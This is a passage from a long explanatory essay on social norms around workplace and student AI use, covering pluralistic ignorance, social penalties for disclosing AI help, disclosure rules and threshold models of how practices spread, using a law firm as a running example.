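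The gap disappears for explaining concepts, which few people object to, and is widest for pasting in text. If students simply overestimated how much everyone uses AI, the gap should appear for every use. Shame would produce this pattern, because students have more reason to hide uses they think are wrong. Gossip would too, because people are more likely to talk about a classmate who pastes in a whole essay than one who asks for help with calculus. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon consider both explanations and add a third, that students may be reporting the worst thing they have seen any peer do. They can't rule this out, although it fits poorly with students' seemingly accurate answers about using AI to explain concepts.

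In a University of Michigan survey, *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 20% of students said they always or usually used AI, while 74% believed that their peers used it that often. Volunteer instructors distributed the survey, so its 1,611 respondents aren't a representative sample. Still, the wording problem that affects the Chicago result can't explain this gap. If the 20% figure is accurate, the typical student does not usually use AI, and the 74% who think otherwise are mistaken. Similarly, 78% said they always or usually followed the rules on AI, but 80% thought their peers followed them only sometimes, rarely or never.

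The indirect surveys of cheating give a rough idea of how much students under-report. They estimate that up to about 34% of students cheat, which is well above the share who admit it when asked directly but well below the 50% who said that their peers paste in AI text. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and saying that peers do it is not an estimate of how many do. Even so, students probably both hide their own misuse and exaggerate everyone else's.

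One reason for the exaggeration, according to Miller's review, is that the most visible members of a group are often unrepresentative. Students at Vassar College in the early 1970s overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal people on campus were the most vocal. Similarly, a student using ChatGPT in a lecture is easier to notice than one writing an essay alone in her room without it.

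To separate the two errors, researchers would need permission to link students' survey answers to their usage logs, and would need to pay those students to guess what percentage of students do each specific thing. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with published analyses of Claude and ChatGPT logs and found similar kinds of use. But the Claude data count conversations rather than students, and the students in the ChatGPT study volunteered their logs, so neither source can show what percentage of students actually do each thing. Indirect questions help, although *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias across many fields, warns that they can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive.

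The bias may also go in the opposite direction at work. Imas expects some people to overstate how much they use AI when their employer wants them to use it. Staff at a law firm that promotes its AI tools could then overreport their use of AI and underreport how often they use its output without checking it.

### Overestimating use and underestimating approval

Research on attitudes to AI seems to point in the opposite direction. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (*Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, June 2026) combines a survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of 261, 247 and 253 people. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this had a medium-sized negative effect on their willingness to adopt it. Part of the effect came from changes in their beliefs about whether AI would work and how risky it was. People therefore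 seem to treat others' supposed scepticism as information about the technology, as well as a sign of what others would think of them.

In a study published in the *British Journal of Psychology*, Zoe Purcell and colleagues showed people examples of AI tools that alter or generate text, audio or video in personal communication, and asked how likely they and others would be to use them. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that 477 UK adults rated others' likelihood of use at 3.73 out of 5 and their own at 2.80. The gap was larger among 765 US adults, who gave others 71 out of 100 and themselves 40. Participants made these predictions in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used such tools, and had to decide for themselves who "others" were.

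The two sets of findings don't conflict, because people can overestimate how common AI use is while underestimating how much others approve of it. Purcell and colleagues found that what people considered acceptable was more closely related to their expectations of their own use than of others' use, which hints at how the two beliefs fit together. People seem to assume that others will use the tools whether or not it is right.

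An associate who held both beliefs would think that everyone at the firm drafts with AI and that everyone would think less of her for doing the same. She would probably use it without telling her colleagues, which would leave their beliefs about approval uncorrected. No study has measured both errors in the same professional group, so this combination is only a plausible guess. Her fear might also be justified, since *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers gave lower ratings to other workers who relied on AI.

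People who are confident that AI use is widespread still rarely notice it in what they read. In experiments described in PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely than others to suspect that a message they received was AI-written. A partner could believe that most associates use AI and still not suspect that a memo from one of them was written with it.

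Managers can also overestimate how popular AI is. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of individual contributors said they were. The executives were judging people below them rather than one another, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance. But it matters for delegation because executives write the policies. A partner who thinks the associates are keen on AI may see no need to ask whether they feel able to refuse it.

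### Why beliefs about approval lag behind

Gossip and visible users can explain why people overestimate misuse. To explain why they underestimate approval, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of a group moving from an old norm to a new one. Suppose the old norm at a firm is to write drafts by hand and the new one is to write them with AI. Each associate can openly support AI drafting (*x* = 1), openly support hand drafting (*x* = −1) or keep quiet (*x* = 0). She chooses whatever gives her the highest value of

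*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the practical benefit of the new norm and *c* is the downside of taking a public position. Her private attitude, *y*, runs from −1 (strongly for the old norm) to 1 (strongly for the new one), and *ỹ* is her belief about the average attitude of the others. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ represent how much she cares about acting on her own view and about fitting in with the others. Keeping quiet is worth zero.

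Suppose that in a firm of 100 associates, 5 openly favour AI drafting, 20 openly oppose it and 75 say nothing. The model assumes that people can observe the average of expressed positions, which leaves out the silent associates. That average is (5 − 20) ÷ 25, or −0.6, even if all 75 privately like AI. Suppose one of them has an attitude of 0.5 and a belief of −0.6, each weighted at 0.5. If the benefit and the cost are each 0.2, as in the main simulations, speaking up for AI is worth 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.3, or −0.05, so she keeps quiet. If five others speak up for AI, the average rises to (10 − 20) ÷ 30, or about −0.33. Once her belief matches the new average, speaking up is worth about 0.08, so she does it, although her own opinion hasn't changed.

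After each round, attitudes and beliefs change by different rules:

*y*′ = *y* + α₁(*x* − *y*) + β₁|*x̄*|(*x̄* − *y*) + γ₁*b*

*ỹ*′ = *ỹ* + α₂(*y* − *ỹ*) + β₂(*x̄* − *ỹ*) + γ₂*b*

The average expressed position is *x̄*, and the Greek letters set how quickly people respond to each influence. An associate's attitude moves towards what others do. It also moves towards what she has just done, because people dislike acting against their own views. Her belief about the others moves towards the behaviour she sees, and also towards her own attitude, because people project their views onto others. The benefit of the new norm can shift both her attitude and her belief.

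Gavrilets and colleagues found that these rules produce pluralistic ignorance even if nobody lies or stays silent. Someone who comes to like AI drafting but still drafts by hand gives her colleagues no sign of it. The first few people to switch barely change the average, so the rest have little reason to revise their beliefs. Private attitudes therefore change before beliefs about them do, and the gap closes only as more people switch. A survey in the middle of this process would find much more pluralistic ignorance than one near the end.

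The gap lasts longer in strict ("tight") cultures than in permissive ("loose") ones. In loose cultures, people act more on their own views, and the benefits of a new practice change their attitudes faster than their beliefs about others. The gap becomes large early on and then closes. In tight cultures, the pressure to conform is stronger and people's behaviour reflects their opinions less closely, so they learn less from watching one another and a smaller gap persists. A beneficial new norm still becomes more widespread in tight cultures, because in loose ones the people most attached to the old norm feel free to keep it.

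Going by the model, publicising the benefits of the new practice helps in a permissive culture, while a strict one needs ways to make dissent safer, such as anonymity or legal protection. A hospital with strict protocols might then need an anonymous way for doctors to say how they use AI, while a small software company might only need to show that using AI works. Applying the model to single organisations is an extrapolation, since Gavrilets and colleagues had whole societies in mind and chose the model's settings on theoretical grounds without fitting them to data. They also left out biased samples of other people's behaviour, so the model can't account for the exaggerated beliefs about cheating.

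### Does telling people the truth help?

If people conform to a norm because they misjudge one another, the obvious remedy is to publish the real figures. More than 25 years ago, many US colleges tried this with alcohol. They stopped emphasizing the dangers of binge drinking and began to advertise that most students drank moderately. Some public health officials say heavy drinking then declined, KQED reports.

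A decline after a campaign doesn't show that the campaign caused it, and comparisons between colleges have given mixed results. Wechsler and colleagues found in 2003 that drinking had not fallen at colleges with such campaigns. DeJong and colleagues randomly assigned colleges to run a campaign or not, and in 2006 they reported less drinking at the colleges that ran one. Their second trial, published in 2009, did not reproduce the result. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on pluralistic ignorance among simulated AI agents, describes behaviour changing rapidly after people learn what others really believe, which is too optimistic as a summary of the drinking campaigns.

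Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service instead of taking a gift card, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs.

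This was a favourable case because the men already approved of the behaviour, the true figure was more encouraging than they had assumed, and it described people sitting in the same room. A campus poster about "most students" has to persuade people who may doubt the figure and who might enjoy drinking anyway. A campaign against AI cheating would also have to rely on cheats to report their own cheating. If a college announced that only 8% of students paste in AI text when the true share was 20%, it would create a new misperception, and students who had seen their friends do it might not believe the college about anything else.

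An Australian trial comes closest to testing the remedy on AI. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) planned to ask 200 university students about their own and their peers' AI use and moral attitudes, with bonuses for the most accurate guesses about peers. They would then tell a random half of another 300 students how much employers value AI skills. The trial would measure how much these students would pay for an AI course, how much they plan to use AI, and whether they find undisclosed use morally acceptable, which a list experiment would also measure. The trial's registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results. The trial doesn't correct students' beliefs about one another, so even a clear result would show only the effect of learning what employers value.

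### When the truth makes things worse

Accurate information can also entrench a practice that most people would rather not have. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured what roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay far more when they thought a larger share of other teenagers used AI. In the working paper that preceded it, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), warnings about the harms of unstructured AI use made parents more likely to want a ban in schools but no less willing to pay.

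Learning that other teenagers used AI hardly changed what parents thought of its quality. They seem to have wanted it so that their own children wouldn't fall behind, which gave them a reason to keep up with other families whatever those families privately thought. Students describe the same pressure. Dartmouth (2026) reports that 39% of students in Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey felt pushed to use AI because their peers did. An accurate report that most people use AI gives anyone who feels this pressure a reason to start.

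The effect of publishing a true figure therefore depends on what people believed before. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that associates check their AI drafts only if they think at least half of their colleagues do. If they believe that 40% check and the real figure is 70%, publishing it will encourage more of them to check. But if they believe that 70% check when only 40% do, their overestimate has been helping to sustain the norm. Publishing the real figure will then give them a reason to stop, and each person who stops lowers it further.

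A firm that found such a figure could instead publish the share of associates who think that everyone *ought* to check, if that share is high. But approval alone won't persuade an associate who expects to be the only one staying late to check cases. Chicago Booth reports a similar conclusion from the experiments with parents, that information campaigns may fail and schools may have to adopt AI tools or rules for everyone at once. The firm would similarly have to change what associates do, perhaps by having them log each case they open, before telling them how many colleagues had been skipping the check.

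## What happens to people who are seen using AI?

When a law firm logs its associates' AI work, the partners can also see who relies on AI most. Heavy reliance could count against an associate even if she has checked every case and broken no written rule. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on someone for breaking a norm. Courts impose formal sanctions when they fine lawyers for citing invented cases, but most sanctions are informal. Colleagues may think less of the person, assign them duller work or stop offering help.

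### Lower opinions and lost jobs

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people to test whether AI users expect others to judge them harshly and whether others actually do. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Dolan (2025) reports in *People who use AI may pay a social price* that those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

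People who worry about being judged for using AI have good reason to. In a study by Reif, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help at all. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the rest. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference, although Reif had expected people to judge a 25-year-old and an experienced worker differently.

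The researchers then had 801 people complete a visual task and say how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had done on the task, which gave them a reason to set prejudice aside. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the candidate who didn't either, while frequent users tended to pick the daily user. An associate's prospects could therefore depend on whether the partner reviewing her work uses AI.

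The penalty also depends on the type of work. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, and people thought AI users were slightly better candidates for those tasks.

All these evaluators judged strangers from a few lines of text. Reif points out that a colleague long known for hard work might be judged less harshly.

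### What workers do when an evaluator is watching

The economist David Almog tested whether the fear of being judged changes how people work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, he hired 450 US freelancers in July 2025 through the online marketplace Upwork. The job was real and paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After making a first guess, workers saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if it differed from their own. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none of them did better without it.

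A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and 30% of them got an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so using AI well should have helped them.

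Workers whose AI use was hidden switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% for workers whose use was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the hidden group and 76.4% in the visible group. On images where the worker and the AI disagreed, the hidden group switched 64% of the time and the visible group 56%.

The workers whose AI use was visible did not make up for this with extra effort. They spent about two seconds longer on each first guess, but their guesses were no better. They also seem to have been no better than chance at choosing which AI answers to reject. Almog simulated what would have happened if the workers whose AI use was hidden had rejected a random 14% of the AI answers they accepted. Their average gain from AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible group gained.

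Almog's model explains why a worker might knowingly give up accuracy. Let *p* be how likely she thinks her first guess is to be right, and κ (kappa) how likely the AI's answer is to be right. If the evaluator cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever *p* is no higher than κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she should switch only when

*p* ≤ κ − λ

where λ (lambda) is the accuracy that would make up for one more unit of reliance in the evaluator's eyes. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.20, she keeps any guess she is more than 65% sure of, including many that the AI would have corrected.

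To learn what the workers feared, Almog let each of them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. He told the visible group that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average. In that group, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of the hidden group. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, but fewer workers chose it in the visible group (48.7%) than in the hidden group (57.3%). So the workers seem to have worried less about looking lazy than about looking as if they couldn't trust their own judgement. Almog had reminded the visible group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have exaggerated the difference. But in a later questionnaire, workers also rated confidence as the least important trait to signal in general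 and the most important to signal when working with AI.

Almog also tried to reassure half of the visible group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they used AI as little as the rest of the group. Many said that the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. The message was only about the workers' record, so explicit approval of switching might have worked better.

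The workers' fears seem to have been realistic, because they penalised AI use themselves. Almog rehired 93 workers from the visible group to score 20 profiles of other workers. They stood to earn more if they were paired with an accurate partner. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more AI answers therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong. If workers expected the specialist to judge them the same way, λ would be 0.36, and they would reject the AI's advice whenever they were more than 49% sure of their own guess.

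This penalty may be rational. If two workers end up equally accurate, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided, and an evaluator may value that. But everyone would have the AI's help in the next job too, so unaided skill should have counted for little. Publishing people's true opinions can help when they underestimate how much others approve, but these workers weren't misjudging one another, so it would probably not have reassured them.

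### Paying to punish

A partner who gives an associate a low score for using AI may only think that she is less able, not that she has done anything wrong. To separate punishment from judgments of ability, Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, let people pay to take money from workers whose results were perfect.

The workers had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five grids, such as frogs among pieces of broccoli. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Afterwards, 491 people in the UK received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody received the destroyed money. In some cases participants saw how often a worker had actually pressed the button, and in others only how often the worker reported using the model.

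| Grids for which the worker used AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use observed | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, people destroyed almost 10% of the bonus even when the worker had no access to the model, so some of the destruction was spite unrelated to AI use. But they destroyed about 36% when a worker had relied on the model for every grid. The median person destroyed only 20%, so a harsher minority pulled the average up. Regular users of language models increased the punishment less as the worker's AI use rose.

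In the top row of the table, workers who said they hadn't used AI lost more than workers who observably hadn't. Niszczota and Grützner explain this by credibility. A record of zero button presses is proof, but anyone who wants to avoid punishment can *say* zero, so people punish honest workers for lies that others might tell. If people punished a suspected liar as heavily as someone who used AI throughout, believing that just 7% of the denials were false would be enough to produce the gap, since 9.7 + 0.07 × (35.8 − 9.7) is about 11.5. Nobody gains by falsely admitting to full use, so people have less reason to doubt that report.

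I would put more weight on the rise in punishment with observed use than on this gap, which is under two percentage points. -->

The workers had to state a number, whereas an associate who hasn't used AI would normally say nothing. People also judged all the cases side by side, which drew attention to AI use. Counting emojis has little point except as a test of effort, but a client can use a sound memo and so may care less about how the lawyer produced it.

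### The disclosure dilemma

Most AI use at work leaves no record that colleagues can see, so people have to decide whether to mention it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that mentioning it lowers trust. Writing for the University of Arizona, Schilke describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, who consistently trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI. According to *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), this happened even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and they learn from an admission that they got less of it.

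A professional who discloses AI use therefore loses esteem for being honest, while one who stays silent risks being caught. Suppose an associate would lose 10 points of a partner's esteem by disclosing and 30 by being caught. She would lose less on average by staying silent as long as the chance of being caught is below one third.

Some people may stay silent about using AI because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that others can already tell. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. The freelancers' most common approach was to disclose AI use only if a client asked. Nearly two thirds believed that clients could usually spot it anyway, and one took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less sure they could spot it, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5, and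 preferred freelancers to tell them without being asked.

### Do better wording and friendlier teams help?

If people object to AI use because they imagine the worst, a fuller explanation might satisfy them. Atlassian, which sells workplace software and benefits when employers adopt AI, tested this in spring 2026 by asking 961 US knowledge workers to rate the same email summarising a business proposal, supposedly by the same colleague. Some saw a note disclosing that the colleague had used AI, and the others saw no mention of AI.

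Atlassian reports that participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed AI use. They also rated this colleague "10x lazier", but that ratio is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a rise from 1% to 10% is also tenfold. Participants were slightly more willing to recommend the colleague when the disclosure said that AI had supported the team and the client (51%) than when it said that AI had saved time (43%), but both figures were well below the one for a colleague who didn't mention AI.

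Participants also described their own team's attitude to AI. Among those whose teams celebrated AI, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and they rated the AI user as more efficient. Atlassian concludes that "Culture is the real fix". But participants weren't randomly assigned to teams, so people who like AI may have joined teams that celebrate it, or may have led their teams to do so. The result is consistent with team norms reducing the penalty, but it can't show that a company could remove the penalty by changing its culture.

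Other evidence on fuller disclosure is mixed. Some people interviewed for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) were willing to disclose if they could explain how little AI had contributed, because they feared they would lose all the credit with a bare label. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust, but the study had only 40 participants. Explaining seems to help little with personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people thought less of someone who used AI for such messages, even when the person was honest about it and had good reasons. They were far less critical of using AI for code or schedules.

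### Requiring everyone to disclose

When disclosure is voluntary, people who disclose their AI use are at a disadvantage compared with those who don't. Requiring everyone to disclose might remove that disadvantage.

Suppose each of a firm's 100 associates writes a memo, 70 of them use AI, and 20 of those 70 disclose it. A partner who knows these figures receives 80 memos without a disclosure, 50 of which involved AI. She deducts 10 points from a memo if she is certain that AI was used, and otherwise deducts points in proportion to the probability that it was. The 20 who disclosed lose 10 points each. The other 80 lose 6.25 each, including the 30 who didn't use AI. If the firm then requires a truthful statement with every memo, all 70 users lose 10 points each and the 30 others lose nothing. The requirement removes the advantage of staying silent, but it doesn't reduce the deduction for known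 AI use.

If 98 associates used AI and 20 said so, those who said nothing would lose 9.75 points, only a quarter of a point less than those who disclosed. The extra penalty for disclosure would almost disappear, even if partners disliked AI as much as ever.

Real evaluators are less consistent than this partner. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. The act of admitting AI use therefore seems to reduce trust somewhat, apart from the information it conveys.

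In Almog's visible group, the evaluator saw everyone's AI use, which is close to a universal rule with perfect records. The workers still cut back on AI and penalised one another for using it. The self-reports in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment resemble a universal rule that nobody enforces, and there the people who truthfully denied using AI attracted suspicion. Many real disclosure statements also go unchecked. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), who helped to design disclosure forms, called the process an "honour" system because nobody verifies the statements. Some planned to keep theirs vague because they feared how readers would react.

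A universal rule also needs a question that everyone understands the same way. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers saw drafting emails as a minor use of AI, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Freelancers were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI, but clients demanded disclosure more under policies that discouraged or banned it, when admitting use is most dangerous. A law firm would probably get more honest answers by asking every associate which cases she opened than by asking whether she made "substantial" use of AI.

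### What colleagues fail to learn

Workers who hide their AI use protect themselves, but they also keep what they know from colleagues. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 knowledge workers in December 2024 and January 2025. None worked for an organisation that explicitly prohibited AI, but a trainee solicitor still avoided mentioning it to older colleagues, who she thought looked down on it. Another participant used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her how, so she didn't learn to fix the next one herself. "She thought I was a genius", he said, and he liked the idea that colleagues would keep coming to him for help.

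When people did talk about using AI, they learned quickly. A software engineer found out at a weekly meeting that colleagues were using AI to write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. He hadn't thought of trying this. When people hide their AI use, they lose such opportunities to learn. They also hide their failures, so each person has to discover the same errors alone.

Some participants removed the signs of AI from their work because they thought the raw output was mediocre and took pride in improving it, not because they were ashamed of using AI. Xia and colleagues call this "critique" to distinguish it from concealment. Coworkers may still not realize that AI was involved, since a well-edited draft shows no sign of it. Other participants didn't mention their AI use simply because they found it as dull a topic as how they used Excel.

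Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck in a Spiral*, interviewed 19 computing students at four US universities. Students closed tabs, dimmed their screens and switched windows when a professor walked past. Some felt bad even when the course allowed their AI use. One who quickly closed ChatGPT after using it also admitted to judging classmates who had it open. Shame made these students hide their AI use but generally didn't make them stop, so they appeared to follow the norm more than they did.

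Being open about using AI can also make it harder to learn, because colleagues may withdraw their help. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 coworkers in two waves and ran an experiment with invented scenarios. People gave less help to colleagues whom they saw as working closely with AI. They suspected these colleagues of laziness and, more importantly, of using AI to avoid responsibility. The suspicion was stronger when the person's work and the AI's were too intertwined to tell who had done what. An associate who discloses exactly which parts she delegated and checked might therefore keep more goodwill than one who only says she "worked with AI", though Wu and Jiao didn't test this.

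### Is the penalty fading?

If people who use AI are more lenient, the penalty should shrink as more people use it. The best evidence for this comes from software engineers. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues had found no such differences.

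Butler and colleagues report that the penalty at this company, a large Chinese technology firm, came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Those reviewers imposed a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for the 41% who had adopted it. The average weighted by group size is about 0.28, close to the 0.31 the researchers measured overall. If 98% of reviewers had adopted AI and each group's penalty had stayed the same, the average would have been about 0.03.

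Butler and colleagues then looked for the penalty at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the engineers in their sample used AI to write code. In autumn 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Labels showed whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, while the junior label lowered both.

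This is encouraging for AI users, but the study has limitations. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they didn't register their analysis in advance. They also didn't check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label, and any who missed it would have made the effect look smaller. The comparison may also have hidden a penalty. Butler and colleagues compared "used AI" with an explicit "did not use AI", whereas Atlassian compared disclosing AI use with not mentioning it. At a company where almost everyone uses AI, claiming not to have used it may look odd or even dishonest, which would lower the baseline ratings.

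Elsewhere the penalty has survived widespread use. In a separate Atlassian survey in spring 2026, 94% of US knowledge workers said they used AI at work, yet the company's experiment that season found a large penalty. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, published in October 2026, reports a study in which 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They saw doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people, which would be hard to explain if familiarity with AI were enough to remove it. Patients may, however, want different things from a doctor than engineers want from a colleague.

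Personal use of AI seems to soften people's judgements more reliably than enthusiasm for technology does. Schilke and Reimann found that a favourable view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly, and Niszczota and Grützner found that people who liked technology or knew about language models did not punish less. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who adopted it early may have been lenient from the start. Workers whose employers make them use AI could still disapprove of it, as the workers in Almog's study did after using it. Researchers could settle the question by running the same experiment on similar people every year.

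Even if the stigma fades, colleagues may react to what AI lets a person produce. Wang (2026) argues in *Inspired or entitled?* that AI use reveals less about a person as it becomes ordinary, so coworkers pay more attention to her results. Wang tested this in an experiment with 240 employees and a field study of 360 pairs of employees and supervisors. When their jobs depended on each other, employees whose coworker got strong results with AI were more likely to ask her how she had done it, and their own work tended to be better afterwards. When they worked separately, they were more likely to feel they deserved equal rewards, and their work tended to be worse. Two associates on the same case might therefore share their methods, while two competing for one promotion might only resent each other's output.

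## How does a way of using AI spread through a group?

Two associates on the same case may teach each other a way of using AI, but it becomes a norm only when most of the group also expect it of one another. A norm can form when an authority imposes a rule, when a respected institution proposes one, or when people adjust to those around them until they all do the same thing. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) treats these as separate routes and uses the word "norm" broadly, to cover both laws and unwritten customs.

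### Laws, codes and gradual agreement

Governments can enforce their rules, but they have to write rules for a new technology before they know what it will do. Baronchelli cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as a cautionary example. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour on country roads and 2 in cities, and required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead. Parliament took 31 years to repeal it. AI use is also hard to police because it leaves almost no trace.

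Baronchelli calls universities and scientific journals informal institutions. They can punish only their own members, who are free to go elsewhere. They also had to react as soon as ChatGPT appeared, so they wrote rules for that tool. Universities watch one another, and many may copy whichever one moved first or has the most prestige. That would teach us less than if hundreds of them tried different rules. Similarly, a small law firm that copies a famous firm's AI policy may end up with rules suited to quite different work.

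The remaining route is for a practice to spread without anyone deciding on it for the group. Suppose some associates mark AI-drafted passages in grey type, others use a footnote and others mention them in the covering email. Models, laboratory experiments and data on language suggest that such alternatives can compete for a long time, with one and then another slightly ahead, until one by chance becomes common enough that anyone who wants to be understood has a reason to choose it. Those choices increase its lead, and it quickly takes over.

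A norm that forms this way can appear suddenly, with no early sign of which norm the group will adopt. Baronchelli argues that it also needn't be the best one, because differences in quality matter little unless they are very large. He worries that journals could make it standard for authors to declare that they used ChatGPT to edit their text. Authors don't have to declare a human proofreader, so the norm would most burden people who write in a second language.

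People often form habits of using AI before anyone sets rules for it. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed US school principals and found that AI use had spread rapidly, while school policies, teacher training and guidance for students lagged behind. Anyone who writes a rule at that stage has to change what people already do.

### A hundred colleagues

The standard model of how behaviour spreads from person to person comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). The paper defines a person's threshold as the share of the group she must see join in before she does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, migration and new technology too.

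Each person in a group of 100 colleagues might have a different threshold for drafting with AI, meaning the number of others who must already do it before they will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the colleague with threshold 0 starts even though nobody else is using AI. The one with threshold 1 sees one user and joins, the one with threshold 2 sees two users and joins, and this rapid chain, called a cascade, continues until all 100 are using AI.

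If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the colleague whose threshold is 1, the first person still starts using AI, but everyone else is waiting for at least two users, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. A visitor would probably conclude that the first office loves AI and the second distrusts it, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter's general formula is

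*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are at or below *r*. Change stops when *r* equals *F*(*r*), which can happen at more than one level. Suppose that in a firm of 100 associates, 20 always check their AI drafts, 20 never do, and the other 60 check as long as at least half the firm does. If 80 are checking, all 80 will continue. But if a month of tight deadlines pushes the number below 50, the 60 stop checking and the firm settles at 20. It could stay there long after the deadlines have passed, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

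People are less exact than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a *probability* of joining:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the current level of participation, both as percentages. *m* sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. When *m* is 0.2, a colleague with a threshold of 2 who sees one user has a 45% chance of joining anyway, and one with a threshold of 10 has a 14% chance. In the office where adoption stopped at one person, about four people on average would be using AI at the next step.

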